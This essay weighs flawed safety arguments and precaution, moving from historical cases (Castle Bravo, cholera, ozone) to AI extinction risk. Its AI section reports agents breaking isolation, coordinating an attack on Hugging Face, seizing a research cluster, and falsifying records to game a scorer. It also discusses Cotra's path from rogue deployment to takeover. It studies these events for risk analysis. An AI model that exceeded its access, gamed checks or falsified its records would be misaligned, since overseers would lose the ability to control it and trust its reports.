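A safety report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's reasoning A is correct. Someone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the overall probability of catastrophe, which also includes the chance that the reasoning is wrong and the catastrophe happens.

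Take a report that puts the risk at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues suppose that its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a one-in-1,000 chance of happening if it were. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,

so the total is just over one in a million, about 1,000 times higher than the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to one that the argument had been flawed.

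The effect is even greater for smaller estimates. Mangano once mentioned a probability below 10^-40 for a black-hole disaster in a talk at Oxford, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), which objects that such a figure is far smaller than the chance that it is wrong. The table shows what the formula does to estimates of different sizes:

| Report's estimate | Chance the argument is wrong | Chance of catastrophe if it is wrong | Overall probability |
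|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | just under 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 10 billion |

Replacing 10^-40 with 10^-100 in the last two rows would make no practical difference. The overall probability depends entirely on two judgements that the report's authors did not make, so it is much less robust than their calculation seems.

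Ord and colleagues give several reasons to think that flawed arguments are common. One study estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if all papers were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 or 2 per cent of the time. Dar and colleagues' argument about strangelets has around 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the yearly risk of two in a billion that the argument was meant to establish.

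That argument had a gap. In 2005, when the Brookhaven collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would be alive to observe the opposite. They got around this by considering when planets formed. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on ones that had formed early. The Earth formed rather late, which suggests that such destruction is rare.

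The chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term (the chance that the safety argument is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is) has to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overconfident to assume this without a substantial reason.

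Most mistakes in a safety argument would leave the feared disaster as unlikely as it was before the argument was written. When Tegmark and Bostrom allowed for the gap in the original Brookhaven argument, they put the risk from colliders below one in 10^12 a year, a tighter limit than the original one. Similarly, if Giddings and Mangano had misjudged how white dwarfs stop black holes, the disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, black holes within the collider's reach and a failure of Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate. But a mistake in the basic physics could change the odds of several of these conditions at once, so one cannot simply multiply their separate probabilities.

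Mechanisms therefore help to estimate the second term as well as the first. Ord and colleagues consider whether their formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since any proof that this is harmless might be wrong. They answer that there is no plausible mechanism by which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They dismiss the danger because it lacks a mechanism, much as Shue does, but their argument also requires the two acts to be equally likely to cause catastrophe.

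A second argument can reduce the chance of a mistake if it does not share the first one's weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. Unusually, Giddings and Mangano's second argument becomes stronger if their first fails. If the quantum principles behind Hawking radiation are mistaken, black holes may not evaporate, but they probably cannot lose their charge either, so the survival of the Earth and Sun becomes better evidence that black holes are harmless.

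The formula applies to Ord and colleagues' own paper too. They suppose, pessimistically, that there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and people should take safety reports at face value. A report's one-in-a-billion estimate should then become

0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000,000,

or about one in 10 million, which is still 100 times higher than the report's figure.

### The reaction the bomb designers missed

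On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to release 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, but they treated lithium-7 as almost inert. The intense burst of fast neutrons broke up the lithium-7, which produced tritium as well. The designers understood nuclear reactions but left out this important one, and Ord and colleagues take the case to show that a model can fail even when the theory behind it is sound.

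The laboratory that had been right about the atmosphere was wrong about the size of a bomb's explosion less than a decade later. Both judgements depended on listing the important nuclear reactions and working out what they would do. The explosion was about two to four times larger than predicted, an error bigger than the 1.6 safety factor in the atmospheric calculation.

The atmospheric judgement was less lucky than that comparison suggests. The safety factor of 1.6 applied only at temperatures that no bomb could produce across a large enough volume of air. Konopinski and his colleagues had also calculated it with pessimistic assumptions, trying to make ignition look as likely as they reasonably could. The designers of Castle Bravo instead made their best prediction of the yield, which could have been too high or too low. To estimate the largest explosion the fuel could produce, they would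 have had to consider whether the lithium-7 might react.

Experts' failure to see a mechanism is weak evidence that none exists when they have not searched for one. Nobody responsible for the 1954 test expected a 15-megaton explosion, so in the sense that mattered there was no known mechanism for one, and a rule that ignored dangers without a known mechanism would have ignored it.

### Cholera before the germ

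In late August 1854 cholera broke out around Broad Street in London and killed more than 600 people. The physician John Snow found that most of the dead had lived near one public pump, and persuaded local officials to remove its handle on 8 September. No one had yet shown what caused cholera. The Italian anatomist Filippo Pacini described the bacterium that year, but few people noticed, and Robert Koch's work made it widely known only thirty years later.

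Snow's better evidence came from south London, where two water companies served houses in the same streets. The Southwark and Vauxhall Company took its water from a stretch of the Thames full of London's sewage, while the Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream. In *On the Mode of Communication of Cholera* (1855), Snow reported that in the first seven weeks of the epidemic there were 315 cholera deaths for every 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, compared with 37 for every 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. The customers were otherwise much alike, so the water was the obvious explanation.

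Snow did have a mechanism. He had argued since 1849 that something multiplied in the cholera patient's gut, passed into the water supply and infected whoever drank it. He was right about the route but could not identify the infectious agent. His opponents had a more familiar mechanism, in which foul air from rotting matter caused the disease, and some statistics seemed to support it. William Farr, who compiled England's death records, found that cholera killed more people in low-lying districts, where the air was thought to be worse, but those districts also tended to have dirtier water.

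A government committee considered and rejected Snow's explanation. Anyone who judged the two theories by how well established their mechanisms seemed would have wrongly agreed with the committee. Asking for a mechanism can protect people from idle fears, but it can also favour whatever explanation experts already accept.

Removing the pump handle probably saved few lives because, as Snow admitted, the outbreak was already fading. It was still a sensible precaution, since it cost almost nothing. His figures for the water companies could have justified a much more expensive one. But he had those figures because cholera had already killed thousands of people, some of whom had drunk cleaner water than others, and nobody can make a comparison like that for human extinction.

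### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say that it leads governments to fight dangers that turn out not to exist. The researchers Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested this complaint in a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and judged that only four deserved the name:

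- the American campaign against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- fears about the safety of irradiated food
- a warning about southern corn leaf blight, a disease of maize

Some of the other 84 dangers were real, but Hansen and Tickner found that scientists were still arguing about others. In some cases, no government had acted on the alarm, so there had been no mistaken regulation. In others, the precaution had created a new risk, or critics had defined the harm too narrowly.

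The way Hansen and Tickner chose the cases matters even more. They collected the 88 examples from critics' writings and from interviews with experts, not from a sample of all warnings. They accepted only four, less than 5 per cent, as real false alarms. That is a good reason to distrust critics' lists of false alarms, but it is a poor reason to believe the next warning, because it doesn't measure how often new warnings prove false. Their definition also leaves out baseless fears that governments sensibly ignored, which may be the most common kind.

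Two of the four confirmed cases are relevant to the demand for a known mechanism. One began in 1976, when a soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey died from a strain of flu that doctors thought resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. Doctors already understood how flu spreads and kills, which helped to raise the alarm, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine seems to have caused a rare nerve disorder in about one recipient in 100,000.

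Finding the mechanism showed that a cancer warning about saccharin did not apply to humans. Rats that ate large amounts of saccharin developed bladder tumours, and in 1977 the Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban. Congress blocked the ban but required a warning label, which rested on the correlation in animals. Researchers later traced the tumours to solid particles that formed in the rats' urine, and found that human urine is too different chemically for this to happen in people. The American government removed saccharin from its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000.

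### A mechanism before the damage

The ozone layer is the clearest case of people using a mechanism to foresee a harm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published a paper about chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. These gases hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere. Molina and Rowland realised that ultraviolet light would break them apart there and release chlorine atoms, which would destroy ozone in two steps:

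Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second step releases the chlorine atom again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Losing ozone would let more ultraviolet light reach the ground and cause more skin cancer.

The United States banned these gases from most spray cans in 1978, although no one had yet observed any ozone loss caused by them. Laboratory chemistry or measurements of the air gave some support to each link in the causal chain, and the gases were building up, so the case came close to meeting Shue's conditions. A government that insisted on visible damage would not have acted until 1985, when scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their base had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, most of the world's producers agreed to cut production.

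But the chemists had expected a gradual loss of ozone, mainly high in the stratosphere. Their estimates of the eventual loss had also been falling, with the American National Academy of Sciences lowering its forecast from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. Nobody had foreseen a hole over Antarctica. Susan Solomon and others then worked out that ice clouds in the polar stratosphere provide surfaces on which harmless chlorine compounds turn into destructive ones.

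Like the designers of Castle Bravo, the modellers had left out a reaction, and the result was worse than they expected. Molina and Rowland's mechanism was still enough to identify the right gases and justify restricting them. It was much less useful for estimating how bad the damage would be, and an expected value calculation depends on that estimate.

### Which cases people remember

Some of these cases support the demand for a mechanism and others count against it, but counting them would prove little. The physicists' record can only contain successes, because nobody would be left to write about a failure. Even without that bias, three successes are too few to show that such arguments are reliable. If safety arguments of this kind were wrong one time in ten, and every error led to disaster, three in a row would still turn out well 73 per cent of the time. The Oak Ridge measurements are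 more informative than the three survivals because they tested the reasoning and could have shown it to be wrong.

The historical record probably exaggerates how often warnings without a known mechanism proved true. Historians write about Snow's work on cholera because he was right, but few write about people who blamed an epidemic on something harmless, unless the mistake was expensive or cruel. Suppose that people once gave 1,000 warnings with no mechanism behind them and 50 with a good one, and that ten of each kind proved true. A historian who collected only the true warnings might conclude that having a mechanism made no difference, even though 20 per cent of the warnings with a mechanism were true, compared with 1 per cent of those without. Still, ignoring every warning without a mechanism would have missed half of the real dangers.

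A fair test would need a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out, and a record of how strong the evidence for each mechanism was at the time. Researchers could do this for chemicals or medicines, where there are many warnings and the truth often emerges within a few decades. They would have to avoid describing a mechanism as well understood merely because later scientists confirmed it, an easy mistake to make with Snow. For threats to the whole species, the list would be short, and nobody would survive to record that a warning had come true.

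## Whether a catastrophe caused by AI has a known mechanism

Critics often call the fear that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity a Pascal's mugging. They may mean that the probability is minute, or that nobody can say how the disaster would happen. Price rejected the first complaint because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The second is harder to answer, because parts of the feared process have now happened on a small scale while other parts remain guesswork.

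### Five steps to a catastrophe

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, defends a short version of the argument that Müller and Cannon had set out in order to criticise it. Its first premise is that AI far more capable than people is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such AI poses an existential risk. Spelled out as a chain of causes, the argument has five steps:

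1. Companies build very capable AI systems.
2. Some of these systems pursue aims that their makers did not intend.
3. The systems can act in the world.
4. People fail to stop or correct them.
5. The harm becomes irrecoverable, because everyone dies or humanity permanently loses control of its future.

If each of the five steps has a 90 per cent chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is 59 per cent. At 50 per cent each it is about 3 per cent, and at 10 per cent each it is one in 100,000. People can therefore disagree enormously about the chance of catastrophe even if they disagree far less about each step.

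Müller and Cannon object to the second step. They argue that a system able to escape human control would have to outdo people at nearly every kind of thinking, including thinking about ethics. If its aim was to make as many paperclips as possible, it could work out that killing everyone to make more of them was wrong, and change its aim.

Häggström replies that the system would need a standard for comparing aims, and the only one it has is its present aim. Switching to protecting ecosystems would usually not lead to more paperclips, so the system would keep making paperclips. It would also tend to protect itself and gather resources, because both help with almost any aim. He leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that could change such a system's behaviour.

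His reply assumes that the system has a definite aim to protect. Developers train today's systems on examples and rewards rather than writing an aim into them line by line, so they can find out only by observation how closely a system's behaviour matches what they wanted.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It ran many copies of them, called agents, which it meant to keep apart and off the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later investigated. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

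The agents ran programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. No human had directed them to do this. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible and were trying to get a passing score anyway, a much narrower aim than taking over the world. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the correct answers but believed the scorer would reject them because of how the agents had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how answers were obtained, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

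This is direct evidence for the second and third steps, though in a mild form. It also bears on Müller and Cannon's objection, because the agents joined the attack, partly to help other agents, even though their written reasoning described it as unethical and outside their task. A far more capable system might behave better, but nobody can now count on that.

Human correction worked, although it came late. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed several warning signs in the preceding weeks. One of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the messages were. The last serious attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. OpenAI then began stopping the tests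 and quarantined the model that had played the largest part.

About 7 per cent of the agent records METR examined contained false entries that agents had made about their own actions. These entries were small tests, meant to fool the scorer, not people. But people rely on the same records to find out what agents have done, so more skilful tampering could make the fourth step more likely.

### What the incident does not show

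None of this shows that the agents wanted power for its own sake or would have harmed people to get it. METR did not investigate whether they would have done anything worse in other circumstances. The main model was running with reduced safeguards and, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, was a prototype that the company never intended to release. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI's finding that a model's tendency to break into computer systems can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

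That reduction matters for the public, but less for the feared chain of events, which could begin with an unreleased model inside a company. The measurement is also OpenAI's own. METR's evidence has limits too, since OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential material from the report. The investigators relied on an OpenAI model to read most of the records, and Platformer reports that they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

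Before this incident, METR had documented dozens of others across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which drew on access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, examined whether agents could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR judged that agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to remove. It expected this to change substantially within months.

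### From a break-in to a takeover

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier, which mostly involved single agents taking shortcuts. She thought the most advanced agents would probably be able to establish a lasting rogue deployment within another six months.

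From there, she suggests, the agents could recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company and its development of later models. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those models, which would allow the agents to seize power by force.

Cotra's 50 per cent means halfway, not a one-in-two chance, and the remaining half may be the hardest part. One reader asked what the mechanism of a takeover would be, listed possibilities including a biological attack, nuclear weapons and a sudden coup by robots, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Another reader pointed out that Cotra had predicted only a rogue deployment by then, not a takeover.

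Each stage of her account is understandable, but nobody has observed a group of agents that could survive a determined effort to remove it, let alone one that controlled a company. Her account requires people to keep providing computers and delegating work without noticing what is happening. Companies want to delegate work to AI, so part of this is already under way. The idea that people would fail to notice for long enough is conjecture, though what happened in July makes it less far-fetched.

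The last step in the mechanism depends on which catastrophe is predicted. Someone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why people could never regain control, but not how everyone would die. A system that could copy itself and repair its own machines without human labour might hold power for a very long time, but nobody has built one.

By the earlier rule that the weakest step sets the grade, an existential catastrophe caused by AI has a partial mechanism. Its early steps are well supported, some of them by observed precursors, but its later steps are not. In the strangelet scenario, by contrast, physicists had good theoretical arguments against the early steps. No established theory rules out the later steps of the AI scenario, so scepticism about it has weaker support than the physicists' confidence about strangelets did.

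The July incident should therefore raise some people's estimates more than others'. Someone who had given each of the first three steps a 50 per cent chance, and now regards them as certain, should multiply her estimate of the risk of catastrophe by eight. Someone who had given each of them 90 per cent should raise hers by only about a third. A sceptic who had always accepted those steps, but gave the last two one chance in 1,000 each, would still put the risk at one in a million.

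### Thorstad's doubts about self-improvement

Some versions of the argument include a much faster route, in which AI systems improve AI, the improved systems do so even faster, and they soon become far more capable than people. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has given good enough reasons to expect this. He points out that research tends to become harder as the easy discoveries run out. By one estimate he cites, doubling the number of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Slow steps, such as building chips or running experiments, may also limit progress, and large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller gains in what computers can do.

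AI that does AI research could lead to an explosion or a slowdown in progress, depending on whether research speeds up faster than it gets harder. Suppose the first improvement takes a year, and each new generation of AI does research twice as fast as the last. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and any number of improvements would take less than four years in total. If each takes three times as much work, it takes 1.5 times as long, and ten improvements would take 113 years.

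Recent evidence supports both sides. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical manuscripts as a sign of AI's progress. This was one of the developments behind the title of *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). In the July incident, agents organised research projects that outlasted individual agents. METR thinks a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached the goals they reached together.

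However, research in mathematics can proceed without waiting for chips or large experiments. The July agents duplicated one another's work, came into conflict and put enormous effort into evading a check that did not exist. METR called the AI agents it used for its own analysis "often-unreliable". None of this measures how much AI speeds up the whole process of building better AI, which Thorstad's argument depends on.

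Thorstad's doubts also leave Cotra's scenario largely intact, because people could keep improving AI at an ordinary pace and still hand over too much. A slower process would give them more chances to notice and correct mistakes, so his argument lowers the probability of the fourth step but doesn't make the catastrophe impossible.

### Who gives which probability

The most quoted estimate comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives its results. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers 241 AI models gave to the same question. An earlier tournament compared AI experts with "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) summarises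 the tournament's results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer figures for less extreme harms.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Late 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters | Late 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
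| 241 AI models | 2026 | The same outcome as the researchers | About 10% |
| Experts | May–June 2026 | An AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage | Median 62% |
| Superforecasters | May–June 2026 | The same event | Median 70% |

Even the lowest figure in the table is nearly four times the one in 1,000 that Greaves and MacAskill used as a lower limit. The last two rows concern a far smaller harm than extinction, so they do not show that experts have become more worried about extinction since 2022. The AI models' answers add little independent evidence, since the models are trained on text written by people, probably including reports of these surveys.

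Some people who build AI give much higher figures. Around September 2026 Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50 per cent but gave no time period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. At the low end, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a figure below 0.01 per cent for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, though it takes its figures from other people's lists.

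Survey answers depend a great deal on who is asked. Before a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a slightly different version of the 2023 question was about 50 per cent. These people had chosen to attend, so they were probably more worried than most. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam reports on a survey of over 4,000 AI researchers which suggested that existential risk was not their main worry. This is consistent with the 2023 survey, because someone can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about other things.

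AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that four differently worded questions produced similar medians, three of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent. This suggests that the answers did not depend on one choice of words, but it does not show that the researchers knew anything about the subject. Tim van Erven, who later regretted taking part, complains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism.

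Estimating each step separately partly answers his complaint. Bates took this approach in an older essay, *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, and arrived at about 1.6 per cent. He argues that averages mislead when each step is very uncertain, and that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent. But someone who maximises expected value needs the average. If there is an 80 per cent chance that the risk is 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance that it is 50 per cent, her credence in catastrophe should be 10.8 per cent, even though the risk is probably low.

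### Whether governments should use these numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these estimates. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by deriving it from a reliable theory. Astronomers use both methods for asteroids. Narayanan and Kapoor say that for AI there are no similar past events and no theory of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters therefore have only their own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

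Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show that someone is good at estimating tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95 per cent sure that the first would score better under a common scoring rule.

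That figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same questions, about 110,000 are enough, and about 1,100 of those would concern events with a true probability below 1 per cent. So a habit of exaggerating small risks is easier to detect than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. The harder problem is that skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

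They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it. They place the burden of evidence on anyone who wants to restrict people's freedom. Price places it on those who dismiss the danger, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe would do so much harm. The two principles can both hold if they apply to different decisions, so that investigating a danger requires less evidence than banning something.

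Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that words such as "negligible" are also forecasts, but vaguer than numerical ones. In mid-December 2021 the site's users gave Russia a 34 per cent chance of invading Ukraine before 2023. The figure reached 70 per cent on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded thirteen days later. These forecasts were more useful than the newspaper articles that described an invasion as unlikely, but wars have many precedents, so the forecasts are little evidence of how well people can predict an event that has none.

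One of Hickman's examples is a better argument for using numbers. She imagines someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at one in a million and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down America's power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this person would raise the risk to one in 1,000. A non-robust probability should already reflect the chance that it will rise, so the present figure should be at least one in 100,000, ten times higher than the one given. Nobody could have found that inconsistency if the person had only called the risk very small.

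Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development. They think restrictions would probably increase the risk, but they left the argument for this to a later essay. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The objection is sound, and it leaves governments with no reliable estimate of the risk or of how restrictions would change it.

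*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to improve estimates of AI risk. One team would write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and insurance specialists working separately would estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already have to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. Detailed scenarios could reveal dangers nobody had considered and expose stories that make no sense. But insurers' experience is with damaged buildings and injured workers, so governments would probably learn more from this method about large accidents than about extinction.

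### Shue's conditions and Hansson's tests

Shue's three conditions and Hansson's two tests avoid the need for an agreed probability, but supporters and sceptics of strong precautions can still reach different verdicts:

| Test | Supporters | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Massive loss | Met | Met, if the catastrophe is possible at all |
| Threshold likelihood | Met, because the early steps have happened and AI is becoming more capable | Not met, because nobody understands the last steps |
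| Non-excessive costs | Met, even by a long pause | Met by better security, but not by a pause |
| Alternative effects | Building AI quickly is more dangerous than delay | Delay may be just as dangerous |
| Other causes of the same harm | An international agreement would prevent the harm | If one country stops, others will continue |

The sceptics have the better reading of Shue on threshold likelihood. AI fails his test because, although the conditions for a catastrophe are accumulating, nobody fully understands the mechanism. Ice sheets have collapsed before, whereas no AI has taken over anything larger than a computer network. But failing the test does not rule out action, and if Shue was right about West Antarctica, a danger can meet the test too late to prevent it. Cotra fears that warning of an AI catastrophe could also come too late, because later agents may hide their activity better.

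Shue's advice to look for a condition that every route has in common is more useful here. People must first have lost the ability to switch the systems off, whether the last step is a biological attack or a slow loss of control. Measures that preserve this ability, such as isolating AI agents properly and checking what they do, would therefore help against routes that nobody has thought of.

These measures also do well on Hansson's tests. It is hard to think of a comparably plausible way for better isolation to cause a catastrophe, and a company that adopted the measures would not simply face the same harm from another source. After the July incident, OpenAI delayed some of its training and tightened its security, so at least some precautions were practical.

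A long pause is a harder case. If AI would otherwise prevent a million deaths from disease each year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than one in 8,000. That is a 400th of the risk if the risk is 5 per cent, the researchers' median, and about a thirtieth if it is 0.38 per cent, the superforecasters' figure. If the risk is one in a million, even removing all of it would not justify a year's delay unless future generations count as well.

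The delay could also increase the risk. AI might help prevent a pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, and a pause by careful companies might let careless ones take the lead. OpenAI expects that many other models, including some that anyone can download, will soon match the abilities of those in the July incident. A company that stopped alone would therefore leave much of the danger in place, which counts against such a pause on Hansson's second test. A pause that every developer observed would pass that test, but its supporters would have to show that governments could enforce it and that the extra time would make the systems easier to control.
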